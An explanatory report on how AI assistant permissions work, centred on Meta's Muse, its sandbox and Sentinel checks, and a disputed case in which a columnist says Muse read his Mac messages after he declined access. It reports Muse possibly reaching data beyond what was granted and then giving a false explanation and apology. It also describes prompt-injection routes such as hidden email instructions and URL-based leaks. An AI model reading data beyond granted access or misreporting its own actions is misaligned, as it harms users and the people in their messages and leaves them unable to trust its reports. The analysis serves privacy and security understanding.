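# Can an AI assistant's permission settings be trusted with private messages and cloud data?

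## How an AI assistant reaches private data, and what a permission controls

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model, which is software that takes in text and produces text in reply. The assistant reads a user's data and acts on the user's behalf. For example, it can find a booking reference in old email, draft an answer to a text message or move a meeting. The same program is called an "agent" when the emphasis is on the actions it takes. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's Muse all do this kind of work.

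An AI assistant needs material that people used to share with one service at a time, such as messages, mail, photos and files in cloud storage. The companies say that users decide in settings what the assistant may see. People call nearly all of these settings "permissions", although they have little in common. Some make the phone or computer block the assistant's access, whatever its maker intended, while others are only a sentence typed into a chat window.

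### Five kinds of control, from the firmest to the weakest

An operating-system permission is a grant of access that the phone's or computer's operating system enforces. An app cannot open another app's protected files by itself. It sends a request to the operating system, which checks whether the user has granted that app access and returns either the file or an error. On a Mac, a subsystem called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) does the checking. A macOS process handles the requests, according to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024), so the app's own code has no part in the decision.

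The developer Manton Reece describes a test of this in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026). Reece added code to a Mac app, Micro.blog, to open the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. macOS blocked it because the app did not have Full Disk Access, the permission that lets an app read nearly all files on a Mac. Reece then tried to have the app control Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, which can have its own Full Disk Access. macOS showed a separate prompt asking whether the app could control Terminal. This was one person's test on one machine, but the result is consistent with Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. That document says users must explicitly add any app that needs access to the whole disk, and must also approve apps that control other apps, so that they "don't circumvent other protections".

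The user revokes an operating-system permission by switching the app off in the device's privacy settings. This normally stops the app from reading any further data, but there have been exceptions. *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* quotes a Mac user who withdrew Full Disk Access from an app in 2023 and found that the app could still search the Mail folder. Apple closed the case, saying it could not identify a security issue.

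Account authorization controls access to data held by an online service, usually through OAuth. The assistant sends the user to the service's sign-in page, such as Google's, which shows what data the assistant has requested. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a long string of characters that the assistant's servers send with every later request. Google's servers check the token and release only the kinds of data it covers. The assistant's maker never receives the password. Google lists Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Photos and Contacts among the products whose data outside companies may request. Because the service enforces the limit on its own servers, this control is nearly as firm as the operating system's, but it applies only to requests made with the token. An app with Full Disk Access can read mail that the user has downloaded to a Mac, and an agent that operates the user's own browser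 can read the mailbox in a tab where the user is already signed in. The user can revoke the token on the service's account page, but Google warns in *Learn about linked apps* that the other company may keep data it has already received.

A connector is the switch and software inside an assistant that link it to one service, such as Gmail or Messages. Only the assistant's maker enforces it. Some data requires both a connector and an operating-system permission. Nick Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026) relates Meta's account that its Muse assistant needs both Full Disk Access, a macOS permission, and its own Messages connector to read a Mac's messages. Once the user grants Full Disk Access, only Meta's code keeps Muse out of the messages. Turning off a connector may leave the underlying permission or token in place, so a user who wants to end the access has to turn off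 the connector and revoke the permission or token.

An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before the assistant takes a particular action, such as sending an email. The maker enforces this too, and how it does so affects how reliable the prompt is. If ordinary program code holds the email back until the user clicks, the model cannot send it alone. If the model decides when to ask, the prompt is only as dependable as the model's judgement. Prompts mostly cover actions like sending, buying and deleting, and the assistant has usually read the material by the time one appears. A user who answers each time has no standing permission to revoke, but an "always allow" choice, where the program offers one, lasts until the user finds it and undoes it.

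The weakest control is a plain-language instruction, such as "don't open anything from my doctor". The instruction becomes part of the text the model processes, and no separate mechanism enforces it. The model usually complies because its developers trained it to follow instructions. In a long session, the instruction can drop out of the text the model processes. An email or web page can also contain hidden text that the model treats as a new instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The user can withdraw an instruction by typing another.

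The stronger controls are less precise. Full Disk Access, for example, has no setting that excludes a single conversation. A user can tell the assistant to leave that conversation alone, but an instruction is a weaker control.

### One text message and its copies

Suppose Ana texts Ben that the biopsy is on Tuesday and asks him not to tell Mum. Ben has an AI assistant on his devices and believes it does not read his messages, because he once refused it permission. Whether he is right depends on which permission he refused, because the text is now stored in several places and a different permission controls access to each.

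One copy is a record in a database. On Ben's Mac, Full Disk Access opens it. In *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*, Apple names Mail, Messages, Safari and Home among the data that this permission exposes, along with Time Machine backups, the copies that a Mac makes of itself. The same list has separate entries for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos, and none for messages. An assistant that wants Ben's texts from the database therefore has to request almost everything on the machine. (Apple announced in October 2026 that it would put further controls around the permission.)

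An iPhone has no single permission that gives an app access to everything on the device. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* says that every third-party app runs in a "sandbox", a closed-off area with its own files, and can reach anything else only through services that the system explicitly provides. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* does not list messages among the types of data that an iPhone app can request.

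Android has a permission for reading text messages. Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers* requires an app from the Google Play store to ask to become the phone's default SMS app before it requests this permission. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* also allows the default Assistant app to request it, so an AI assistant qualifies if Ben has chosen it for that role. The permission covers only carrier texts, not WhatsApp or Signal messages, which those apps keep in their own storage.

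Ana's text also appears as a notification, and Android is the more open system here. Android passes each new alert to any app with notification access, as Google documents in *NotificationListenerService*. The developer or the user can limit this to certain types of alert, for instance by leaving out conversations, but otherwise the app gets all of them. Notification access and the SMS permission are separate settings, and Google gives separate steps for turning each one off. If Ben refuses the SMS permission but allows notification access so that the assistant can sort his alerts, it can still read Ana's text. It can also read WhatsApp and Signal messages if those apps show the text in the alert. The assistant gets only new alerts and those still pending, whereas a message database may go back years. Android 15 began blocking untrusted apps from reading alerts that contain one-time login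 codes, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2025), but that block doesn't cover the biopsy date in Ana's text.

Apple's lists include no permission that lets one app read another's notifications. The nearest equivalent is notification forwarding, which since iOS 26.5 has let iPhone users in the European Union send their notifications to other companies' wearables. Apple allows this to comply with EU competition law, as MacRumors reported in *EU iPhone Users Get AirPods-Like Pairing and Notification Forwarding for Third-Party Wearables* (2026). While iOS 26.5 was in beta, Apple added rules to its developer licence on how accessories must handle the forwarded text, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple introduces privacy rules for third-party access to notifications and Live Activities*.

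When Ben opens the message, a Mac app with the screen recording permission can capture it from his screen. An app with the accessibility permission can, in effect, do the same. That permission is meant for tools that help disabled people, and it lets an app read and operate what is on screen. Apple warns in *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* that the permission also gives an app the user's "contact, calendar, and other information". Android has a similar permission. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the devices at each end can read it, but it doesn't stop these apps because the message is already unscrambled when it appears on Ben's screen.

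| Copy on Ben's device | Mac | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the database | Full Disk Access | No permission listed; the sandbox keeps apps out | SMS permission, for carrier texts only |
| Notification | No separate permission; a banner is also part of the screen | No permission for apps; in the EU, forwarding to accessories | Notification access |
| Pixels on the screen | Screen recording or accessibility permission | No permission listed; Ben can hand over a screenshot | Accessibility permission |

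Another copy may be stored in a cloud backup. By default, Apple holds the encryption key to an iCloud Backup and can decrypt it, according to its *iCloud data security overview*. Messages in iCloud, a separate service that syncs conversations across a person's devices, is end-to-end encrypted. But if Ben uses both services, his backup includes a copy of the key to Messages in iCloud, so Apple can read those messages too. He can turn the backup off, and his device will then make a new key for future messages. Or he can turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups, only on his own devices.

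Ana's phone also holds a copy of the message, and her backup may too. If she has not turned on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can still read her copy whatever Ben has done, a weakness that Heer points out. Likewise, even if Ana refuses every assistant on her own phone, anything Ben has let into his can still read her message.

### Locks and rules

The three systems differ in how much they rely on technical barriers and how much on rules for developers. The iPhone relies on barriers, and apps cannot request access to messages. It is less strict about cloud files. Apple says iPhone apps get access to iCloud Drive by default once the user signs in to iCloud, and the user has to turn it off for each app that should not have it. The Mac also uses barriers, but one of its permissions removes almost all of them at once. Some people have granted that permission to Terminal for convenience, and an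 assistant that runs as a command inside Terminal then has it too.

Android has more, smaller permissions, and Google relies largely on its store rules to keep developers from combining them. Google forbids apps to derive SMS data by "alternative methods", including other permissions, and requires them to respect a refusal. In principle, that closes the notification route that Ben left open. Google is even stricter about accessibility. *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists assistants among the apps that do not count as accessibility tools, and prohibits such apps from using the permission to plan and carry out actions autonomously. These apps must also explain their use of the permission on a separate screen and get the user's active consent.

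These rules are conditions for selling an app through Google Play, and Google enforces them by reviewing apps and removing offenders. The phone itself will pass a notification to any app that has notification access. Google has started to build some of the rules into Android itself. In the second beta of Android 17, the system blocks activation of the accessibility permission for apps on phones enrolled in Google's opt-in Advanced Protection Program, as heise online reported in *Android 17*.

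### Where the text goes next

Once the assistant has read Ana's text by one of these routes, the words are inside a program on Ben's device. Unless the model also runs on that device, the program sends them to servers that its maker owns or rents. Some agents work on a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in a data centre, and keep the user's data there between tasks.

The server puts Ana's text into the model's input together with Ben's question, and the model writes an answer. Reading the text does not change the model, which retains nothing once the input is gone, but the chat history keeps the answer. Many assistants also keep a memory, a set of notes carried from one conversation to the next, and Ana's appointment is the sort of fact that ends up there. The company may also train later models on users' conversations if its terms and the user's settings allow it. If it does,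 nobody can delete her sentence from the finished model the way they would delete a file.

All five controls act near the start of this chain. If Ben revokes a permission on Wednesday, the assistant reads nothing new from that source, but what it read on Tuesday remains everywhere it was copied. To remove those copies, he has to clear the chat history and the memory, and ask the company to delete the rest.

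### Four kinds of failure and six questions

Imagine that Ben's assistant brings up the biopsy, to his surprise. Any of four things may have happened:

- The assistant or its maker ignored a setting. Ben had switched the Messages connector off, and the software read the database regardless.
- The text came by a route that Ben had not refused, such as the notification on his Android phone.
- Ben gave consent that he did not understand. He granted Full Disk Access so that the assistant could tidy his downloads folder, and did not realise that his messages came with it.
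- An attacker hijacked access that Ben had granted knowingly. Hidden text in an email instructed the assistant to collect his recent messages.

Ben sees the same thing in each case. Asking the assistant how it knew will not settle which case it is, because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour. He needs to know because each case has a different remedy. An ignored setting calls for a repair, and perhaps a regulator. Clearer wording would have helped in the case where Ben was tidying his downloads, but it would not have stopped the attacker. Real cases can also fall under two headings. For example, someone who leaves the notification route open has often not understood what notification access includes.

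Six questions help in judging any particular setting.

1. Does something that the assistant cannot override enforce it? For Full Disk Access the answer is yes, and for a typed instruction it is no. A connector switch depends on the maker's code.

2. Does it cover every route to the data? The Android SMS permission covers one of at least three.

3. Did the user understand it? The name "Full Disk Access" mentions neither mail nor messages.

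4. Can anyone check what the assistant read? Apple's settings show which apps hold a permission, which is not a record of the files they opened. Even that list has gaps. If a user opens a folder from within an app, the app can keep its access without appearing there, according to *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*. For its own AI features Apple offers somewhat more: its *App privacy access settings* describes a report of the requests that a Mac sent to Apple's AI servers over the past 15 minutes or seven days.

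5. Does it withstand attackers? A permission that the user never granted still blocks an assistant that an attacker has tricked. One that the user did grant gives no protection, because the operating system cannot tell the user's errand from the attacker's.

6. Did the other people in the conversation have a say? Ana had none. Every prompt and switch that governed the copies on Ben's devices was his to answer, and she never learned that there was a question.

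## Meta's Muse: the permission system as its makers describe it

Muse is a personal AI assistant from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 for iPhone, Android and the web, and released a Mac app within two weeks. People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it keeps working on a task after they close the app. It can book travel, fill in forms or try to get a bill lowered. Most people can use it free, while heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta restricts it to people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days, as cited in Columbus's *Meta patched Muse's zero-day,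 but security teams still lack visibility* (2026).

On launch day Meta also published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), a long technical account of the design by Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at the company's AI lab. Sheasha writes that Meta's engineers trained the model to resist prompt injection, but assumed that it would still make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes reach it through the material it reads. They therefore built barriers around the model to limit the damage.

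### A separate computer for each user

Each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, a Linux computer with its own browser and storage that no other user's agent can reach. It holds the data the user puts into Muse and the credentials for any service the user connects.

Inside that machine, the agent works in a closed-off area that Sheasha calls the runtime cell, which also holds its tools and the user's working files. Muse can act as administrator there, installing programs and running code it has written. Outside the cell, Linux gives that administrator only the rights of an ordinary user. The cell has its own file system and virtual network connection. Meta also withholds certain powers from programs in the cell, including the power to inspect other processes or reconfigure the network.

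Emails and web pages from strangers end up in this cell, so Meta keeps the security software, including the store of credentials, outside it. Muse uses stand-ins, which Mathrubhumi (2026) calls surrogate tokens, for passwords and card numbers. It never handles the originals, which stay in an encrypted vault. According to Meta (2026), this applies even to a password that the user types into Muse's browser. For purchases, the payment service Link generates a card number that works only once. An attacker who tricked Muse should therefore be unable to steal the user's email password, but may not need it, because Muse can already open the mailbox.

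A second set of models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) also runs outside the cell. They inspect what the agent sends to its main language model and what comes back, looking for prompt injection among other things. A hidden instruction that fools the main model has to get past these as well, and some probably will. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers an earlier version of the model behind Muse, found it susceptible to prompt injection when it acted as an agent. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects one user, which suggests that it does not consider the problem solved.

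The last barrier is Sentinel, a process that checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet or to a connected service. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel decides by looking for a policy, a stored rule that authorises the action. Sheasha says the agent cannot override Sentinel.

This makes Muse's approval prompts firmer than those of an assistant whose own model decides when to ask. But Sentinel is Meta's software on Meta's computer, and the user has to trust that it works as described. How much of it is ordinary program code is also unclear. Ordinary code can look up a stored rule, but Meta calls Sentinel an "agent" in its launch announcement. If a language model makes some of the decisions, clever wording might mislead that model too.

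A developer's experiment gives some idea of what the cell contains. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to archive every file it could reach and send the archive to James's own Google Drive, which Muse did. The archive unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes and appeared to hold the session's whole file system, including Muse's internal documentation, logs, SSH key files and memory files. James asked for James's own files, so this was not a breach, and James treats a claim in the chat about escaping the cell as unverified. But the experiment shows that the agent could reach the assistant's notes about its user, which were in the same place where it handles text from strangers, and that a very large transfer can leave the machine when the user wants it to. Sentinel presumably found a policy that covered the upload, or James approved it.

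### Answering the landlord

Suppose Ben now uses Muse. He has connected his calendar and email account, and allowed Muse to read and send email. On his phone he types "answer my landlord's email".

The app passes the sentence directly to Ben's virtual machine. There the agent combines it with instructions and notes from memory and sends the result to the language model, which runs elsewhere. Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the machine for inference, the step in which the model produces its reply. The classifiers inspect both the text sent to the model and the reply.

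The model responds with a request to search the mailbox. The request has to leave the virtual machine, so Sentinel checks it. Ben authorised Muse to read his mail when he connected the account, so Muse can search without asking him. Software outside the cell supplies the real credential, and the mail service returns the message in which the landlord asks whether a plumber can come on Tuesday morning.

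Muse now looks at Ben's calendar, where Tuesday's entry reads "drive Ana to biopsy". Muse may also search his older mail for the lease, to see who pays for the plumber. Ben has authorised both sources, so again he gets no prompt. Each new piece of text goes out to the model as the first did. The model then writes a polite draft explaining that Tuesday is difficult because Ben is taking a friend to hospital for a biopsy.

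Muse stops to ask for Ben's approval only now, because sending an email is one of the actions that Meta says require it. Ben reads the draft, deletes the part about the biopsy and approves the rest. The prompt has kept the landlord from learning anything about Ana, but the calendar entry has already passed through the cell, the classifiers and the model's servers, and Muse may have made a note of it.

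Ben received only one prompt, after Muse had searched two or three sources. Meta did this deliberately. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving them all by reflex, which makes the prompts useless. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them. This is a sensible way to stop an assistant from sending the wrong email, but it does much less for someone worried about which emails the assistant reads.

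Ben could have set stricter limits. Users can separate read access from write access, and restrict a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Allowing Muse only to read would have prevented the last step of this example but none of the earlier ones. A permission that expired after the landlord's email would have protected Ben's mail better, because Muse could not have gone back to the mailbox the next day.

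Reading and sending are harder to separate on the web. A web address can contain text, so a hijacked agent could leak a sentence from Ben's mail just by opening a page whose address includes it. This is a good reason for Sentinel to check ordinary network traffic as well as the actions of connectors. Sentinel then has to distinguish harmless page requests from leaks, often without asking the user, because few people would use an assistant that asked before opening each page.

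### The user's own Mac

All of these barriers are in Meta's cloud. The virtual machine holds none of Ben's data until he connects something, and each connection adds one service. The Mac app, by contrast, runs on a computer that already stores his files, mail and messages, and Full Disk Access gives it nearly all of them at once. It is disputed whether Muse followed Meta's own rules for reading messages on one columnist's Mac.

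The runtime cell does not extend to the Mac, where the app is subject to macOS permissions instead. Sentinel probably does not help much either. Meta says it checks what leaves the virtual machine, but a message that the app reads on the Mac travels into the virtual machine. Sentinel can still stop Muse from forwarding the message to somebody else, but by then the text is already on Meta's computer. Meta's launch announcement predates the Mac app and describes no equivalent of Sentinel for the user's own device.

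The cloud vault keeps Ben's passwords away from Muse, but the Mac app needs its own token to control the agent. Columbus reports that on 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw that let malware already on a Mac capture that token, and that Meta fixed it within a day.

### What Meta promises and what it reserves

Meta promises that users choose which apps Muse connects to and can disconnect a service whenever they want. Muse has a list of ready-made connectors, and Sheasha writes that it can also build its own for any other service with a suitable programming interface. The user would still have to supply a login, but someone who checks only the standard list could underestimate how many services Muse can reach.

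Muse also provides what Meta calls a "complete audit trail" of everything it has done and plans to do. This improves on Apple's list of permissions because it records actions, and it might have let Ben see that Muse opened his calendar. But an entry such as "checked email" would not show him which messages Muse had opened, and Meta does not specify in the announcement whether the trail includes this detail. The trail is also a tool for the individual user, and Columbus found that companies' security teams had no central view of what Muse could access, which matters if an employee connects a work account.

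Memory is central to the product. Muse acts on details a person has mentioned only once, and the Muse Wonder models, which Meta introduced in October, help agents remember details, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things, but they first have to know what it has remembered. Some of those memories will concern other people. One of Meta's examples is an assistant that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party. Meta does not explain in the announcement whether disconnecting a service also removes what Muse has already read from it.

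By default, Meta can use people's queries to its models, Axios reports, and users who do not want this have to turn it off. Meta's announcement also describes an opt-out from having "interactions" used for training, but does not define the word. In the landlord example, Ben typed four words, but the model also received his landlord's email and the calendar entry about Ana. A user who wants to be sure that such material stays out of future models would need to opt out, and Ana has no setting that lets her do this for the entry about her.

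Meta also says that Muse does not share conversations, or the data in the virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. This is a clear and important commitment from a company that depends on advertising revenue, but it does not stop Meta from reading the data. Meta's description of a planned alternative, the Muse Confidential VM, shows that the company has the technical ability to look inside an ordinary user's virtual machine. The Confidential VM would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it".

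Meta promised the Confidential VM for later in 2026 but appears not to have released it as of early December, so users still depend on Meta's policies and internal rules for protection that the new version would provide through encryption. The ordinary virtual machine sends text to a language model, which has to process it in readable form, and Meta's announcement does not explain how the confidential version would avoid exposing the text at that stage. Encryption also would not change what Muse reads on the user's behalf, so Muse would still find the biopsy in Ben's mailbox even though Meta could not access the data.

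Bambridge (2026), in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the British and American terms of service and found that Meta is liable for more of the agent's mistakes in Britain. American users therefore carry more of the risk themselves, even though the barriers that are supposed to prevent the mistakes are Meta's.

Meta's announcement gives the least detail about reading data in the background. Muse makes suggestions unprompted and, in Meta's words, "comes back when something changes". To notice a change, it has to keep checking the sources it watches. Meta does not say how often Muse checks, how much it reads each time or whether the user can limit it to reading only on request. The announcement also does not mention notifications, which are another way to read messages on an Android phone. Someone who connects a mailbox to answer one email could easily not realise that the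 assistant may return to it later. They would then have consented to something they did not understand, even if every part of the system worked as designed.

### Meta's case for trust

The technical part of Meta's case is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on the model always behaving well. Meta separates the model from passwords, puts an independent check between the model and the internet, and offers outsiders money to attack the system. Sheasha says that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and claims only that they should be rarer and less harmful. The design gives good grounds for that claim about password theft, unauthorised purchases and emails sent in error, because these harms happen when something leaves the virtual machine, which is the point Meta protects best.

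Meta's launch documents also argue, mostly by implication, that the company would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from misusing anyone's mail. Muse is useful only if people connect their accounts, and they will disconnect them if they feel betrayed. Subscriptions also bring in some money without advertising. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) describes the emphasis on privacy as a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data.

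That incentive is real, but it works best on failures that users notice. An email sent to the wrong person produces a complaint the same day. Unnecessary reading usually gives the user nothing to complain about, and Meta can benefit from it, because an assistant that has read more can make better suggestions and, unless the user opts out, supply more training material. Millions of people downloaded Muse while the version that would lock Meta out was still only a promise, so the market did not force Meta to have its strongest protection ready first. In Britain, Meta launched Muse in late November only after revising its terms in talks with the competition regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The regulator did not specify which clauses changed, so it may not be responsible for every difference that Bambridge found. Still,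 competition for customers had not produced the same terms in the United States.

Outside groups have been less willing to accept Meta's assurances. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, treats the product as mass data collection in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. In *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation raises the concern that agents may behave unexpectedly once people have given them access to a lot of personal data. Meta's design addresses unexpected actions, but its protection against Muse reading data unexpectedly depends mainly on the user having chosen the right permissions at the start and on Muse keeping to them.

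## The columnist's Mac messages: a disputed case

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a technology columnist at the American business magazine *Inc.*, reported that Muse had used his private text messages after he refused it access. Meta replied that Muse cannot read a Mac's messages unless the user allows it. Two Mac developers who looked into the case think Meta is probably right that macOS would have blocked Muse without Full Disk Access. That does not explain what happened with Muse's own Messages connector, which Aten says he declined and later found switched on.

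### The suggestion and the apology

The dispute is about Muse's Mac app, which can do much more than the iPhone version. As Gruber explains in *I'll Wait* (2026), the iPhone app is sandboxed because Apple insists on it, while the Mac app can operate the whole computer. Apple either bars such apps from the Mac App Store or requires special approval that is hard to get, so Meta distributes this one from the web. People who install it therefore depend on macOS permissions and Meta's own software to contain it, rather than on the App Store's restrictions.

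Aten was texting Stephen Robles, his co-host on the podcast Primary Technology, about the new iPhones. Moments later, by his account, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten hadn't asked for any of this. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* quotes him as writing, "I never gave it permission to read my messages." He remembered explicitly choosing not to.

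Muse often makes unsolicited suggestions. Landymore (2026), in *Meta's New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released*, reports that Reece Rogers, a writer for *Wired*, told Muse about wanting to save for an expensive holiday, and Muse offered to help with savings the next day. Rogers had given Muse that information, whereas Aten thought he had kept Muse away from his texts.

When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it answered that it had been watching his notifications. Landymore reports that it apologised but did not clearly explain how it had watched them. David Singleton, who works at Meta's AI lab, replied to Aten on Threads, Meta's social network, that Muse had not scanned his notifications. He said that Muse syncs data from Messages if the user permits it, and that it asks for Full Disk Access to find files. This implied that Aten had turned these on. Aten insisted that he had granted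 none of the required permissions, and said that Meta had not explained how else Muse could have known.

Aten later looked at Muse's settings and found that Messages "was enabled", although he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages", according to the follow-up article in *Inc.* that Heer quotes. He also claimed that Muse had uploaded his Messages database to Meta. As Heer understands the follow-up, Aten seems to have turned Full Disk Access on for Muse and then off again, which would matter a great deal if correct. Aten does not say this outright, and Heer found the order of events confusing even after reading both articles.

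Some news coverage was more certain than the evidence allowed. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) is cautiously titled, but its summary states as fact that Muse "is stealing Apple Messages, past and present" and uploading them even when told not to. Two days later, the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote only that Muse had "reportedly" read a columnist's messages without explicit permission.

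### Meta's answer

In Meta's main reply, which Heer relays, spokesman Andy Stone said Muse needs both Full Disk Access and its Messages connector. Meta says the user controls both.

Stone's account of the design is believable, but it does not settle what happened on Aten's Mac, because Aten says he refused the connector and then found it on. Stone and Aten could both be right. If Aten had allowed Full Disk Access for some other purpose and the connector came on without his choosing it, Muse would have met both of Meta's conditions even though Aten had refused to share his messages.

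In Reece's test, macOS kept Micro.blog out of the Messages database, which supports the part of Stone's answer about macOS. Micro.blog is a fair stand-in for Muse because both run outside Apple's sandbox. A prompt appeared when Micro.blog tried to go through Terminal, and Reece argues that Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

Reece's test makes an accidental bypass of the block unlikely. It does not support Reece's conclusion that "no amount of mischief from Meta" could get past the block, because Reece was not searching for flaws in macOS, and the test would not have detected an app that exploited an unknown one.

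Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, tried to reproduce the circumstances Aten described. He concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer quotes him as saying there was "no other plausible explanation". Neither developer's work applies to the connector, because macOS does not control that setting.

### Why Muse's own explanation is weak evidence

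Singleton denied the notification story, and Reece thinks Muse "hallucinated" it, meaning the language model produced a plausible but false statement. If so, Muse apologised for something it had not done, and the first explanation Aten received led everyone to investigate the wrong cause.

A language model answers a question by writing text that fits the material it has been given. To answer Aten correctly, the model would have needed a record of how his messages had reached it, and it may well not have had one. If ordinary program code in the Mac app copied the messages to Meta's cloud, the model received the text only afterwards and could have identified the source only if the software had labelled it. The model has no access to the app's code and does not automatically receive a list of the permissions macOS has granted. It will usually answer anyway, because its training rewards answers.

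Notifications were a natural guess, because on Android they are a common way for one app to read another's messages. Macs had a similar weakness for years. According to 9to5Mac, macOS temporarily kept every notification, including the text of iMessages, in a single unencrypted database. Apple tightened this in the 2024 version of macOS, judging by the title of a post, "Sequoia Finally Addresses Notification Center Privacy", listed in Tsai's *Posts Tagged "Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)"*, an index on a blog for Mac developers. A model's training data would have included many descriptions of apps reading notifications, so it could easily have produced this explanation whether or not it was true.

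The apology is no better as evidence. A chatbot apologises when a user complains because its developers have trained it to respond politely, so Muse might well have apologised for a different accusation if Aten had made one. When a company apologises for a data leak, readers can reasonably assume that somebody has investigated and found one.

TechRadar's article says that Muse "lied" about what it had done. A lie requires knowing the truth and hiding it, but nothing in the case suggests that the model had the right answer available. In one respect this is worse than lying, because Muse could just as easily have produced a false reassurance. If Aten had not received the suggestion and had only asked whether Muse could read his texts, it might have answered "no" while the connector was on. A user who wants to know what an assistant can reach should look at the settings in the app and in macOS.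 The assistant's answer is useful only if it comes from a log that the user can also check.

### Five possible explanations

The explanations differ mainly in what they assume about the two switches at the moment when Muse obtained the texts.

| Explanation | Full Disk Access | Messages connector |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten grant | On, because Aten allowed it | On, because Aten allowed it |
| Unclear setup screen | On, perhaps for finding files | On, though Aten thought he had declined |
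| Fault in Muse | On | On, or ignored, although Aten had declined |
| Bypass of macOS | Off | On or off |
| Reading from the screen | Not needed | Not needed |

**A forgotten grant** fits the developers' findings and the hint in Aten's second article. People set up new apps quickly, and someone who tries many for work could easily forget one click. But Aten would have to have forgotten two, and he specifically remembers refusing one of the permissions. His account of the other also seems to have shifted, from never granting it to perhaps granting it for a time. That is a reason to treat his memory with some caution, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the connector.

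**An unclear setup screen** would explain more. Singleton described two separate requests, one to sync Messages and one for Full Disk Access to find files. A user who refuses the first and accepts the second will reasonably believe that the messages are safe, but only Meta's own switch still protects them. If a later screen turned on several sources at once, or repeated the Messages request in vaguer words, Aten could have agreed without noticing. The exact screens that Meta showed new Mac users in September would be good evidence, and the company must have them.

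**A fault in Muse** best fits Aten's statements that he declined and that the setting later read "enabled". An update might have reset the switch to its default, the phone and Mac apps might have recorded different choices as current, or a programmer might have treated Full Disk Access as consent to every source on the Mac. Any of these would count as ignoring a setting, even though macOS worked correctly and Stone's two conditions were met. So far, the only evidence for a fault is what Aten remembers and what he found in the settings.

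**A real bypass** would be the most serious explanation, because it would mean that refusing Full Disk Access does not protect a Mac's messages from Muse. Bypasses of macOS permissions exist. Tsai's list of posts includes one from October 2024 titled "TCC and Gatekeeper Bypasses", and the Mac user who withdrew Full Disk Access from an app in 2023 found that the app could still search the Mail folder. The 2023 case resembles Aten's if he turned the permission on and then off again. Heer says that Aten's account, read that way, points to a possible security problem in macOS.

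Muse may have copied the database while the permission was on, in which case Meta's cloud would have kept the old messages after Aten turned it off. But a stored copy could not include a conversation from a few moments earlier, so this explanation depends on the order of events. Unix-based systems such as macOS also generally check permission when a program opens a file, not each time it reads from it. An app that had the database open when Aten revoked access might have kept reading until it quit, though nobody has shown that this happened.

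No one has established that Muse bypassed Full Disk Access in Aten's case. A deliberate bypass would have been an enormous risk for Meta to take for some text messages, because anyone can download Muse's Mac app and examine it. When Apple announced new limits on Full Disk Access shortly afterwards, it complained about how developers were using the permission but didn't mention any way around it. That is only modest evidence against a bypass, since Apple might not advertise a flaw it had yet to fix.

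**Reading from the screen** gets less attention in the dispute, but it is worth considering because the Mac app is meant to operate the computer for its user. Such an app usually needs the accessibility permission, the screen recording permission or both. With either one, it could have seen the chat with Robles in an open Messages window, or the editor's message in a banner. Reece's test did not cover this route. Reading the screen would explain why the suggestion arrived so quickly, and would make what Muse said about notifications partly true. But Singleton denied that Muse had scanned notifications, and reading the screen does not explain why the connector was on or how Muse could have uploaded a whole database. If Muse had brought up a text from last year that Aten had not opened since, the screen could be ruled out as the source.

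The most likely explanation is that Full Disk Access was on for at least part of the period and that either a confusing screen or a fault caused the connector to be turned on. The published facts do not show which, and the difference matters because better wording would fix a confusing screen, whereas a fault would mean that Muse had not followed the columnist's answer.

### The records that would settle it

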